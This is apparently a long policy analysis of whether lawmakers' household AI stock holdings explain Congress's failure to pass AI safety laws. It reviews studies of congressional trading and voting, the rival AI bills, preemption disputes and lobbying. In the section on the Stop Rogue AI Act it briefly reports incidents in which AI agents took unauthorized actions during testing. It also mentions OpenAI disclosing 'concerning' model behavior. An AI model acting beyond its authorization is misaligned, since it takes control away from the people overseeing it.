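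Comparing stocks within an industry is especially important for AI. Fortune (2025) reported in January on an analysis in which members' 2024 portfolios beat the S&P 500, mainly because they held a lot of stock in big technology companies. Representative David Rouzer of North Carolina had the best estimated return, at 104.1 percent. He mainly held funds he had bought years earlier that were heavily invested in companies such as Nvidia. Comparing his return only with the S&P 500 might raise suspicions of inside information, but his long-held investments in technology are the more likely explanation.

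An ordinary average return doesn't rule out insider trading by some members. If five members out of 250 made illegal trades and the rest invested badly, the group's average return could still fall below the market's. Most lawmakers rarely learn confidential information that would move a share price, so it may be more useful to compare members who have a lot of access to information with members who have little.

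Wei and Zhou made roughly that comparison in *Captain Gains on Capitol Hill* (2025). They matched members who went on to become congressional leaders with similar members who didn't. Before the promotions, the two groups earned similar returns. Afterward, the leaders outperformed their peers by up to 47 percentage points a year.

That gap is enormous, but a handful of very successful portfolios could account for much of it, because few people become congressional leaders and fewer still trade individual stocks both before and after. Matching also can't rule out every other difference between the groups. For example, a new leader may hire a better investment manager at about the same time.

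The study also has evidence that doesn't depend on the size of the gap. As Fortune (2025) reported in December, leaders' trades predicted good or bad corporate news over the following year. Their sales, though not their purchases, also predicted how many hearings and regulatory actions followed. Leaders help decide which hearings happen and which bills move, so they could plausibly know about such events before investors. Or they could just be quicker to sell when a company's public troubles make a hearing likely.

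Companies whose stock the leaders owned also tended to win more federal contracts over the next one to two years, especially contracts awarded without competition. Wei and Zhou suggest that leaders may "shape policy outcomes to enrich themselves", which would abuse a conflict of interest even if the leaders never traded on inside information. But leaders may also buy stock in companies whose government business is already growing, in which case the companies would have won the contracts anyway. Returns can't separate these explanations because they don't measure what the investor did in office.

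## Whether holdings change what lawmakers do on AI

Some readers of Sludge's report concluded that Congress hasn't regulated AI because so many of its members' households own AI stocks. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. Regulation would lower the value of the investments.
2. The members know this and care about it.
3. It changes how they vote, what bills they write or which problems they treat as urgent.
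4. Enough of these members are in a position to stop a law.

If any of these is false, the investments don't explain the missing law, though they could still be an ethical problem. For example, a member might vote against a safety bill to protect her Nvidia stock, even though the bill would have failed anyway.

### Which investments a law would hurt

An AI law could be anything from a reporting requirement to a ban, and a law that hurts one AI company can help another.

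| Kind of law | Likely to lose | Could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules for developers | Small developers | Large developers, security companies |
| Limits on chip exports to China | Nvidia and other chip designers | US companies that buy the same chips |
| Preemption of state AI laws | Few AI companies | AI developers |
| Limits on new data centers | Equipment suppliers, chip designers | Owners of existing data centers |

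Some of the cost of following safety rules is about the same for large and small companies. Suppose a testing requirement costs every developer $10 million a year. Microsoft, which takes in more than $80 billion a quarter, could easily afford that. A start-up with $20 million in annual revenue would have to spend half of it on testing. The rule could protect Microsoft from new competitors, which would give a household with Microsoft stock a reason to support it.

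A much stricter measure would hurt almost every investment Sludge counted. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. According to Common Dreams, their bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a federal regulator exists. Developers would need fewer new chips and data centers, so their suppliers would lose business too.

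Export limits take customers away from Nvidia, but Microsoft and Amazon might get chips sooner or more cheaply as a result. A household that owns all three stocks could lose on Nvidia and gain on the other two.

The first premise is hardest to defend in the case of preemption, a federal law's power to override state laws on the same subject. California's SB 53 makes developers of the most capable models disclose safety information and report incidents. An August opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argued that such state laws increasingly work as national standards. A federal law that overrode them and put little in their place would lower developers' costs. CREW notes that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta reportedly lobbied for a federal ban on state AI laws in 2025. Investors in those companies may therefore want Congress to pass a lenient AI law.

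Limits on new data centers would reduce sales for Vertiv and Nvidia. They could also let the owners of existing data centers charge more, because customers would have fewer alternatives.

A portfolio can therefore give a member a reason to oppose particular bills, but not regulation in general. Testing its influence requires first identifying which companies each bill would hurt.

### How much a member could lose

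Most members of Congress earn $174,000 a year. The table compares that salary with what a household would lose if a new law cut the value of its AI investments by 5 percent.

| AI investments | Loss from a 5 percent fall | Loss as a share of salary |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $2,500 | 1.4% |
| $440,000 | $22,000 | 13% |
| $10 million | $500,000 | 287% |

The middle row is the average minimum in Moore and Shaw's updated October count, excluding the Pelosi and Gottheimer households. A $50,000 portfolio can lose $2,500 on an ordinary bad day. One law would likely cost only the few largest investors more than a year's pay.

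Even for them, a single vote protects very little money, because one vote rarely decides whether a bill passes. A member with $10 million of AI stock would lose $500,000 if a bill cut the stock's value by 5%. If the member has a one in 1,000 chance of casting the deciding vote, voting against the bill saves them $500 on average, less than a working day's pay. A committee chair with the same holdings and an even chance of stopping the bill would save $250,000 on average.

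But people don't always calculate like this. A member who owns Nvidia shares may read more about the company, or find its executives' arguments more convincing, without thinking about the share price. In *The Personal Wealth Interests of Politicians and the Stabilization of Financial Markets*, Tahoun and van Lent (2016) also cite research on cheating in which people broke rules for small sums.

Members usually know at least roughly what their households own, even when someone else manages it, since they have to file the disclosures themselves.

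### Studies of how investors in Congress voted

The best evidence that investments affect votes comes from the 2008 financial crisis. On 29 September the House rejected a $700 billion rescue of the financial industry by 228 votes to 205, and share prices plunged. Four days later the House passed an amended version by 263 to 171.

Tahoun and van Lent compared the 126 House members who had money in banks and other financial companies with the 308 who didn't. In their model, investors had a 67 percent chance of supporting the first bill, compared with 41 percent for the others. On the second bill, the chances were 73 and 54 percent.

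Investors also differed from other members in other ways, so the researchers matched each investor with members who had no such investments but were similar in party, donations from financial companies and how strongly voters in the district opposed the rescue. The gap on the first bill shrank from 26 percentage points to about 12, or to about 13 when they matched on ideology instead of party. Roughly half of the original gap therefore seems to come from differences other than the investments.

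The Senate results were much weaker. Wealthier senators were somewhat more likely to support the rescue, but the study's other measures of financial interest had no significant link to the vote. With only 100 senators, a modest effect would be hard to detect.

Peterson and Grose (2020), in *The Private Interests of Public Officials*, studied both rescue votes and three others. They recorded more than 100,000 assets from House members' disclosures, many of which were handwritten, and tested whether members were more likely to vote for bills that helped companies whose stock they owned. They adjusted for party, ideology, campaign donations, total wealth and conditions in the district.

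| House vote | Members in the analysis | Stocks tested | Increase in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank deregulation, 1999 | 397 | Citicorp and Travelers | 1.1 points |
| Derivatives deregulation, 2000 | 334 | Five large banks | Not significant |
| First financial rescue, 2008 | 417 | Failed or restructured financial companies | 5 points |
| Second financial rescue, 2008 | 418 | Failed or restructured financial companies | 5 points |
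| Auto industry rescue, 2008 | 393 | General Motors and Ford | 8 points |

The last column compares a member who owned none of the stocks with one whose portfolio was unusually concentrated in them (one standard deviation above the average). Most owners would have smaller holdings, for which this model would estimate smaller effects.

Only the auto result is statistically strong. The estimates for the other three positive results are 1.4 to 1.7 times their standard errors, and researchers usually look for a ratio of about two before they rule out chance. Peterson and Grose counted these results as significant under a more lenient threshold. They also cite a 1983 study of farm investments and farm votes that found no direct effect.

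Both research teams warn that they haven't proved that the stocks caused the votes. A rescue also differs from AI regulation because it sends money to companies in danger of collapse, so shareholders could lose almost everything if it fails. A rule requiring safety tests would probably lower a share price by a few percent at most, and it might even raise the price.

Peterson and Grose expected investments to matter most on complicated questions that voters don't follow closely, and least when party leaders demand a particular vote. On that theory, investments would be more likely to influence decisions on a technical change to chip export licenses than on a ban on superintelligent AI, which voters can easily understand.

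### Favors and leaders

Lawmakers can help a company in ways other than voting. Tahoun (2014), in *The role of stock ownership by US Members of Congress*, tested whether stock ownership helps politicians and companies keep exchanging favors when they can't put the arrangement in a contract. In theory, a politician who owns a company's shares would lose money by harming it, so the company has more reason to trust and support that politician.

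In an earlier draft, which covered 642 companies from 2004 to 2007, Tahoun found that members' investments in companies that gave to their campaigns were about 33 percent larger than their investments in companies that didn't. Companies where ownership and donations were more closely linked won more government contracts. When members sold their shares, the companies tended to stop donating and lost later contracts.

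That pattern fits an exchange of favors, but a member who loses interest in a company for other reasons may also sell its stock and stop helping it at the same time. The study measures donations and contracts, so it doesn't show that owning Nvidia stock would make a member oppose an AI bill.

Party leaders can influence many votes besides their own. In *Political Power, Personal Portfolios, and Risks for Corporate Governance*, a summary of their study of leaders' trades, Wei and Zhou (2025) reported that after a leader buys a stock, the leader's party votes more often for bills that help the company and against bills that would harm it. The evidence that the party's votes change after a leader sells a stock is weaker.

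This finding is the most relevant to the claim about AI, because leaders largely decide which bills reach a vote. But the study's data, which run from the mid-1990s to 2021, include only twenty lawmakers who traded both before and after they became leaders. A leader may also buy a stock because the party already plans to help the industry, so the purchase would come before the votes without causing them.

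### Members may buy what they already believe in

A representative who thinks AI will make the country richer has reason to buy Nvidia stock and to oppose limits on AI. She might still vote against regulation if she sold every share. Researchers call this selection, because people who choose to invest already differ from those who don't.

Aiken, Ellis and Kang (2017), in *Do politicians "put their money where their mouth is?"*, found that members with similar beliefs hold similar portfolios. More liberal members, for example, put more money into funds and companies that meet social or environmental standards. According to a summary by The Journalist's Resource, the data ran from 2004 to 2012 and the pattern held within each party. Comparing Democrats only with Democrats would therefore not remove the problem.

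Geography causes a similar difficulty. Eggers and Hainmueller found that members' portfolios lean heavily toward companies in their home districts. Khanna represents part of Silicon Valley, and many of his constituents work for technology companies. A member from such a district who defends a local company could be doing so for the voters, the stock or both.

Tahoun and van Lent tried several ways to separate the effect of lawmakers' investments from that of their beliefs. They looked at 56 House members who had owned financial stocks in earlier years but sold them by the start of 2008. Those members presumably still believed in banks, yet they were no more likely to support the rescue than members who had never invested. The researchers also checked votes on unrelated subjects, including a trade agreement, and found no consistent difference between investors and others.

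Their most inventive test used the pension plans of 84 members' spouses. Members whose spouses' plans lost money in 2008 were about 23 percent more likely to support the rescue than members whose spouses' plans gained. Members can't control those returns, so the researchers argue that the result reflects money rather than belief. But almost any plan with a lot of stock lost money that year, so the losses partly show which couples were comfortable owning stocks. The returns also cover the last three months of the year, most of which came after the votes.

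Together, these tests make it fairly likely that money had some influence in 2008, but they don't reliably measure how much. Nobody has run similar tests for AI.

### Whether enough investors are in the right places

A modest influence on individual members can decide a close vote but hardly matters otherwise. In 2008, a 12-percentage-point effect on 126 investors would have added about 15 votes for the rescue. Without those votes, the first bill would still have failed and the second would still have passed.

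If Sludge's 105 members are spread evenly across Congress, about 85 are in the House and 20 in the Senate. An effect as large as the one in 2008 would move about ten House votes and two or three Senate votes. Ten votes could defeat a bill in a close House vote, but no major AI safety bill has lost that way. The bills have stalled earlier, in committee or while waiting for leadership to schedule a vote.

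The investments of the members who run committees and set the schedule therefore matter far more than the total of 105. Speaker Mike Johnson decided to send the House home in September. If his household owned no AI stock, other members' investments could explain his decision only indirectly, for example if Republicans who held AI stock had pressed him to avoid a vote. Sludge's published totals can't show whether they did.

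### The vote on state AI laws

The Senate's clearest recorded vote on AI regulation went against the industry. The House had passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment removing a version of that ban. Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, sponsored the amendment, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

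PBS reported that Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep the ban. Jerry Moran, Shelley Moore Capito, John Fetterman and John Boozman, whose households had bought Google stock that May, therefore all voted to remove a ban that Google had reportedly lobbied for. Campaign Legal Center counted 56 senators whose households own individual stocks, so at least 55 of them voted against the companies' position.

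The vote shows that senators who invest in AI don't always side with AI companies. It doesn't show whether investments have a smaller influence, because senators with and without them voted almost identically. The outcome was also clear by then, so senators who voted to keep the ban would have annoyed their home states without helping their portfolios.

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, had championed the ban and negotiated a weaker version with Blackburn. When she abandoned the deal, even he voted to remove the ban. Any influence from investments would more likely have shown up in those negotiations than in the final vote.

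The opponents also had ordinary policy reasons. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans valued their own states' AI laws and objected that the proposal put popular internet grants at risk.

### Investors who support limits on AI

Khanna's position is harder to reconcile with his household's finances. He supports blocking superintelligent AI until stronger safeguards exist, a policy that could reduce the value of the household's AI stocks by much more than 5 percent. Even a 5 percent fall would cost the household between $170,000 and $420,000, or roughly one to two and a half times his salary.

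His investments may still influence him despite his support. Backing a proposal that has little chance of passing is unlikely to cost a shareholder money, and it may appeal to voters. His choices on a bill that was about to pass would be more informative.

Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the top Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, has proposed a tax that would hurt some of his family's investments more directly. In August 2026 he suggested taxing data centers a "low single-digit" percentage of their gross receipts, which is all the money they take in before expenses. A 2 percent tax on a data center that took in $100 million and made a $20 million profit would be $2 million, or a tenth of its profit. Wyden also wants to end some of the industry's tax breaks, including immediate write-offs for servers.

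Pirate Wires (2026), a technology and politics outlet, reported that his wife owned more than $1 million each of Nvidia, Alphabet and Apple stock, and between $500,000 and $1 million each of Amazon and Microsoft. His wife and two of their children also had $103,000 to $246,000 in a data center fund. Together with a stake in the hard-drive maker Seagate, these investments were worth at least $4.3 million. The total has no maximum because the disclosures put three of the stocks in an open-ended range.

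Pirate Wires found ten members, including Wyden, who had investments in AI or data centers and had also sponsored limits on data centers or expressed skepticism about them. The article suggests that these members' concerns may not be genuine, given their investments. Common Dreams treated similar investments as a possible reason for opposing regulation. If both interpretations are accepted, a member's investments would count against her whether she opposed limits or supported them.

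The ten members also aren't evidence of how investors usually behave, because Pirate Wires looked for members who had both the investments and the skepticism. To learn whether investors are less likely to support limits, a researcher would also have to count the investors who oppose limits and the supporters who own no AI stocks.

### The September letter

The letter asking Johnson to keep the House in session allows a better comparison because many members could have signed it and didn't. *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) puts the number of signers at 107, half of the 214 House Democrats on the spring 2026 list. Gottheimer, Khanna and Nancy Pelosi all signed. If Democrats with AI investments signed much less often than other Democrats, that would be some evidence for the claim, and anyone with Sludge's full list of names could check.

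Signing the letter didn't commit a member to a particular law. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, drafted it, according to InternetUA's *Конгресмени-демократи закликали спікера Джонсона скасувати перерву через ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of American reporting. The letter mentioned the AI Kill Switch Act, which would preserve people's ability to slow or shut down AI systems, and the FRONTIER Act, which would set up a national regulatory framework. A member could want the House to debate these bills and still oppose the parts that would cost AI companies the most.

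### Gottheimer's bill on AI agents

Critics of Gottheimer can cite the Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill on AI agents that he and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced on 9 September 2026. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) linked the bill to several incidents in which agents took unauthorized actions during testing.

The bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that writes technical standards, to explain how organizations can find AI agents on their networks, verify who built them, monitor them and cut off their access. According to Common Dreams, critics object that the guidelines are voluntary and not enough to control the industry.

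That is mostly right, since a private company could ignore the standards. But federal agencies and contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and use agents, according to a press release from Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office (2026). The government buys so much software that the requirement could push suppliers to follow the standards for other customers too.

Gottheimer has also asked for stronger rules than the ones in his bill. In June, he said that the "purely voluntary nature" of a White House order on AI "lacks real teeth", and he wanted developers to share dangerous models with the government before releasing them (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026). In March, he criticized a White House plan to block state AI laws (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026), even though such a plan could help Microsoft, in which his household has invested.

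He may have proposed a mild bill in September because of his household's investments, but there are other possible reasons. A Democrat in a Republican-controlled House needs Republican support, and voluntary standards are easier to agree on. It also isn't clear that a stricter version would hurt the household's stocks. Rules for agents might raise Microsoft's costs as a seller of agents, but Microsoft also sells security software. The bill's supporters include Palo Alto Networks, a security company that could gain customers from it.

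### How a study of the 105 could work

No one can observe how Gottheimer would have written the bill if his household had owned only index funds. Khanna might have taken the same position without the stocks, or an even stronger one. Individual cases therefore can't settle whether investments change members' behavior. A study of many members can estimate the effect by comparing people who are alike in most ways except their investments.

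The researchers would first choose a set of decisions, such as votes, committee amendments, sponsored bills and the September letter. Before looking at anyone's portfolio, they would record which companies each decision was likely to help or hurt. Otherwise they could unintentionally classify the decisions in a way that made the investors look guilty or innocent.

The researchers would then need a comparison group. Campaign Legal Center's table separates members who own individual stocks from those who have only funds, use blind trusts or own no stocks. The fairest comparison is with members who own individual stocks but none in AI, since they are also comfortable with the stock market. They would match members by party, ideology, committee, campaign donations and the importance of technology companies to their districts.

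Comparing members who own different AI stocks would better test whether holdings influence votes. A member who owns Nvidia but not Microsoft has more financial reason to oppose chip export limits than one who owns Microsoft but not Nvidia. Both are probably optimistic about technology, so if only the Nvidia owner opposed the limits, a general belief in AI wouldn't explain the difference. If the two voted alike on export limits, safety rules and data centers, money would be a less likely explanation for their votes.

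The researchers could also check whether members changed their positions on AI after selling or inheriting AI stocks. Inheritances are especially useful because the member didn't choose the stock. *Detecting Information Channels in Congressional Trading via Temporal Graph Learning* (2026) introduced a dataset on lawmakers' trading that could save the researchers some work, but they would still need annual disclosures to find stocks that members bought long ago and never traded.

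The main obstacle is the small number of AI votes. Campaign Legal Center counted 202 House members whose households own individual stocks. If about 85 of them have AI investments and 117 don't, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 14 percentage points between the groups on one evenly divided vote, which is larger than the matched estimate from 2008. Reliably detecting a 5-point effect would take about 16 such votes, and more if the same members tended to vote the same way across votes.

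## Other explanations for the absence of a federal AI law

Congress had already passed several laws that deal with AI when it left until after the midterms, so Common Dreams went too far in writing that it had left "without passing any laws to regulate the technology". Moore and Shaw were much closer to the truth with their narrower claim in September that Congress had been unable over two years to advance laws placing AI under greater oversight.

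### What Congress had passed

The clearest example is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes, and requires online platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, sponsored it in the Senate, and the House passed it 409 to 2. It regulates one harmful use of AI, but not how companies build or test their models.

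Congress has also put AI provisions into the annual defense policy act. The act passes nearly every year, so members add measures to it that might fail alone. The act for fiscal year 2021 coordinated federal AI research and required the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary guidelines on managing AI risks. The act for 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a committee on the military consequences of future AI systems. These provisions mostly apply to federal agencies, not the companies that develop AI.

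As of September 2026, no federal law specifically required developers to test advanced models before release or to report serious safety incidents, and none created a regulator with the power to stop a release.

Even "unable to advance" is a little too strong. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that eleven bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor. One of the bills would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and undergo outside audits.

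### The warnings and the recess

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before 2030. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that Coxon had just quit Anthropic after four months, giving up his shares in the company. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, replied that he and others really did believe AI could kill everyone. Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action.

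That Saturday, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing AI development, and the other leading developers endorsed the idea. Speaker Mike Johnson responded on television the next day. *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) reported that Johnson wanted the companies to take responsibility for safety and would call members back for a vote "if we had a solution". House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries called for "decisive action now" to slow development.

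Trump called the issue a "hoax" on social media. On 15 September, Johnson said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The House left for recess the next day, despite a letter from Democrats asking Johnson to delay it. McDaniel's *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* (2026) noted that the House would not return until after the November elections. Meanwhile, OpenAI had disclosed six new cases of "concerning or unexpected" behavior by its models, according to PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026).

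On 29 September Trump hosted Amodei, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and other executives at the White House. They signed a joint commitment that makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. The commitment adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

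### The rival bills

Congress had dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The main safety proposals range from testing programs to an outright ban.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligent AI | Bernie Sanders (I-Vermont), Greg Casar (D-Texas) | Permanent ban, with a pause on advanced AI until a regulator exists |
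| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (D-California), Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) | Developers must be able to slow or shut down powerful systems, and Homeland Security could order a shutdown |
| Energy Department testing bill | Josh Hawley (R-Missouri), Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) | Federal program to test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control |
| AI Safety Board bill | Mark Warner (D-Virginia), Brian Schatz (D-Hawaii) | Enforceable standards, with board access to models 45 days before release |
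| FRONTIER Act, July version | Jay Obernolte (R-California), Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) | Audits, incident reports and public safety plans, with three years of preemption |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan | Independent evaluations and power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (D-California) | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
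| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Don Beyer (D-Virginia), Sara Jacobs (D-California), Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards and limits on growth in capabilities |

The last three were the leading proposals in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders. It is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

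The bills differ so much that a member could want regulation and still oppose most of them. The SAFE AI Act, for example, might seem far too strong to a supporter of the Energy Department's testing program and far too weak to a supporter of Sanders and Casar's ban. In mid-September, Roll Call judged that no bill had enough support to move. From outside, disagreement over how to regulate AI looks much like a lack of interest in regulating it, since neither produces a law.

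### Who controls the schedule

The eleven House bills got through committee and then waited for the majority's leaders to schedule a vote, which suggests that the main obstacle came after committee. If members were blocking bills to protect their stocks, committees would have been an obvious place to do it, since at least 44 members with household investments in AI sit on relevant House and Senate committees. Investors could still have weakened the bills in committee, which a count of bills wouldn't show.

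The leaders had time for other subjects. *House Republicans may stick around — but not for AI work* (Wu, 2026) reported on 2 September that Republicans wanted to finish bills such as the annual defense policy act. On the day it left, the House also passed a bill that, according to an Associated Press report, would require state utility regulators to consider making data centers pay the full cost of the new power they need.

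That vote is some evidence against the idea that AI investments kept bills off the floor, because Amazon and Microsoft run large data centers and don't want to pay more for electricity. But the bill posed little threat to their shares, since it only required regulators to consider the change. Johnson also had an ordinary political reason to schedule the vote just before an election, when voters were worried about their power bills.

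Speaker Johnson's control of the schedule explains where a bill stopped, but not why he stopped it. His stated reasons were that Congress knew less about the technology than the companies did, and that they disagreed about what the safeguards should be. He may also have wanted to avoid a fight with Trump, who opposed new restrictions.

Democrats are due to retake Congress in January 2027, which should help show whether Republican leaders or members' household investments were the main obstacle to AI bills in the House. If it was the leaders, bills should start reaching the House floor, even if about as many members own AI stocks as before. If it was the investments, a change of leaders should make much less difference, unless the new leaders own fewer AI stocks. Several Democrats told Solender in September that AI would be a priority in the next Congress.

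### Sixty votes, one objection and a veto

Overcoming a Senate filibuster takes 60 votes. Republicans hold 53 seats, so a bill with all of their votes would need seven more from Democrats or independents, and a bill with the votes of all 47 Democrats and independents would need 13 Republicans.

The Senate's 60-vote threshold for ending a filibuster can stop a law that most senators want. If 57 senators supported mandatory safety tests, the other 43 could block the bill even if none of them owned AI stock. An explanation based on stocks would require investors to persuade or outvote other senators, but a filibuster needs the support of only 41. By contrast, the ban on state AI laws that senators rejected 99 to 1 in 2025 was in a budget bill, which needed only a simple majority.

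The threshold mostly matters before a vote, because leaders rarely spend floor time on a bill they expect to fail. On 15 September John Barrasso, the Senate's second-ranking Republican, said he didn't see a solution "to the point that it's going to have a vote". *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing leaders for a vote on their bill anyway.

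On 29 September, Warner asked the Senate to pass the AI Safety Board bill by unanimous consent, which avoids a recorded vote but allows any senator to block the request. Cruz objected, so the request failed. His objection doesn't show how many of the other 99 senators supported the bill.

Cruz said the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he wanted a role for "independent judges". He was working on a separate bill with Klobuchar and John Thune, the Republican leader. Warner had said he hadn't spoken to a member of either party who thought Congress didn't need to act. Members could agree that Congress must pass something without agreeing on the text, which is much harder.

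Trump could veto any bill Congress passed. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, so a bill he opposed would need far more Republican support than the filibuster requires. His opposition also gives Republicans a reason to avoid the subject whether or not they own AI stocks. If that reason matters most, they should become more willing to vote for a law when Trump accepts one, even if their portfolios don't change.

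His administration appears to have moved toward more control without waiting for Congress. Hashim and colleagues write that Schiff's approval requirement would in effect write the administration's current approach into law. The White House has also given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. These steps could make a law seem less urgent to some members, though a later president could drop the requirements.

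### The dispute over state laws

Disagreement over preemption probably best explains why talks between the parties failed. Many Republicans want one national standard to replace differing state rules, but many Democrats won't give up state laws unless the federal replacement is strong.

To see how this can block a law, suppose the parties rank three outcomes as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
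|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | Federal law that overrides state laws | No federal law | Federal law that leaves state laws alone |
| Democrats | Federal law that leaves state laws alone | No federal law | Federal law that overrides state laws |

Each party prefers some federal law to none, but prefers no law to the other party's bill. Passing a bill in the Senate normally takes votes from both parties, so nothing passes. Individual members' views are more varied than this, and a stronger federal standard could persuade some Democrats to accept preemption.

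In June, Obernolte and Trahan proposed a draft AI bill that would override some state laws for three years. One safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission also rejected it. The sponsors introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) described the bill as setting uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

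In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak. Cruz, the committee's chair, said any federal standard had to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws".

If household investments drove members' positions, those who own shares in AI developers would tend to accept preemption, which the developers generally want. Josh Gottheimer, whose household has one of the largest AI portfolios in Congress, instead joined the other co-chairs in rejecting the June draft. April McClain Delaney, who has an interest in an AI drug company through a family trust, co-sponsored a bill to repeal Trump's order against state AI laws, according to Office of Rep. Don Beyer's *Beyer, Matsui, Lieu, Jacobs, McClain Delaney Introduce Legislation*. Her case is weaker evidence than Gottheimer's because that order may have little effect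 on a drug developer.

If preemption is the main obstacle, removing it from a bill should gain Democratic support and lose Republican support. Support for the FRONTIER Act has so far shifted in roughly that way. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte, who led the original, isn't formally a sponsor. Trahan says they are still talking. Obernolte may object to other parts of the bill.

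### Disagreement about risk and China

Members also disagree about how dangerous AI is. Johnson thought the warnings about human extinction were overstated. One senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that such extreme predictions usually undermined a person's credibility. A member who doubts the warnings has little reason to support a pause on AI development, whether or not they own Nvidia stock.

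Johnson also argued that a moratorium would make the United States "lose our edge to China". On this view, safety rules are themselves risky, because a Chinese developer could overtake American companies while they wait for approval. The argument is much stronger against a long pause than against a requirement to report incidents, which would hardly slow developers down. Cruz also described AI development as an economic and ideological race with China when he blocked Warner's bill.

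Differences in belief can produce a split between the parties, but the investments Sludge counted are spread too evenly between them to produce one. If every member with a household investment in AI opposed a new law and every other member wanted one, about 77 percent of Republicans and 83 percent of Democrats would want it. The real gap was far wider, since in September the calls for urgent action came mostly from Democrats, while Republican leaders showed little interest.

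Differences in belief did not explain all of that gap. Democrats could demand a vote without writing a bill that would pass, and Republicans had reasons not to contradict their president. Some Republicans were exceptions. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican whose spouse owns a small stake in an AI company, called for a special session on AI. Hawley wanted mandatory tests before companies released their most advanced models. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned a bill for an AI kill switch, according to *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

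A member's position on chip exports could help show whether their concern about China is sincere. A member who opposes safety rules in order to stay ahead of China should usually support limits on selling it advanced chips, even though those limits hurt Nvidia. If the member mainly wants to protect Nvidia stock, they should oppose both the safety rules and the export limits. At hearings in early December, members of both parties attacked Huang over claims that the company Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia chips to China. Huang said he hadn't known about the alleged diversion. Votes would be a better test than harsh questions, because a vote for tighter export limits could hurt a shareholder's investment much more.

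### Lobbying

Sludge (2026), citing the consumer group Public Citizen, reported in February that one in four federal lobbyists had worked on AI in 2025. Eleven large technology companies spent more than $105 million on federal lobbying that year. Neither figure measures lobbying against AI regulation. A lobbyist who mentioned AI in one meeting could count as having worked on it, and the companies also lobby on subjects such as taxes and trade.

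Lobbyists can influence members who own no stocks. They explain complicated technology to busy offices, suggest wording for bills and warn about possible effects on jobs. Academics told the Associated Press that this teaching role gave AI lobbyists an edge over impartial policy groups. If lobbying matters more than investments, heavily lobbied members who own only index funds should move toward the industry's position more than members who have large AI portfolios but little contact with lobbyists.

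Large technology companies reportedly lobbied for a ban on state AI laws in 2025, but the Senate rejected it almost unanimously. Stopping a bill is usually easier than passing one, because a bill has to get through every stage and its opponents need to stop it at only one. Lobbying that failed to win the ban could therefore still help prevent a federal safety law.

AI companies also want different laws. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the most supportive of Senate Commerce Committee talks in September, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups worried that the talks would let the industry police itself. When developers ask for opposite things, their lobbying can delay a bill even if none of them wants a delay. Schatz suggested a simpler motive when he asked whether companies heading for enormous stock market listings would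 regulate themselves at the expense of profit.

### Industry-funded staff trips

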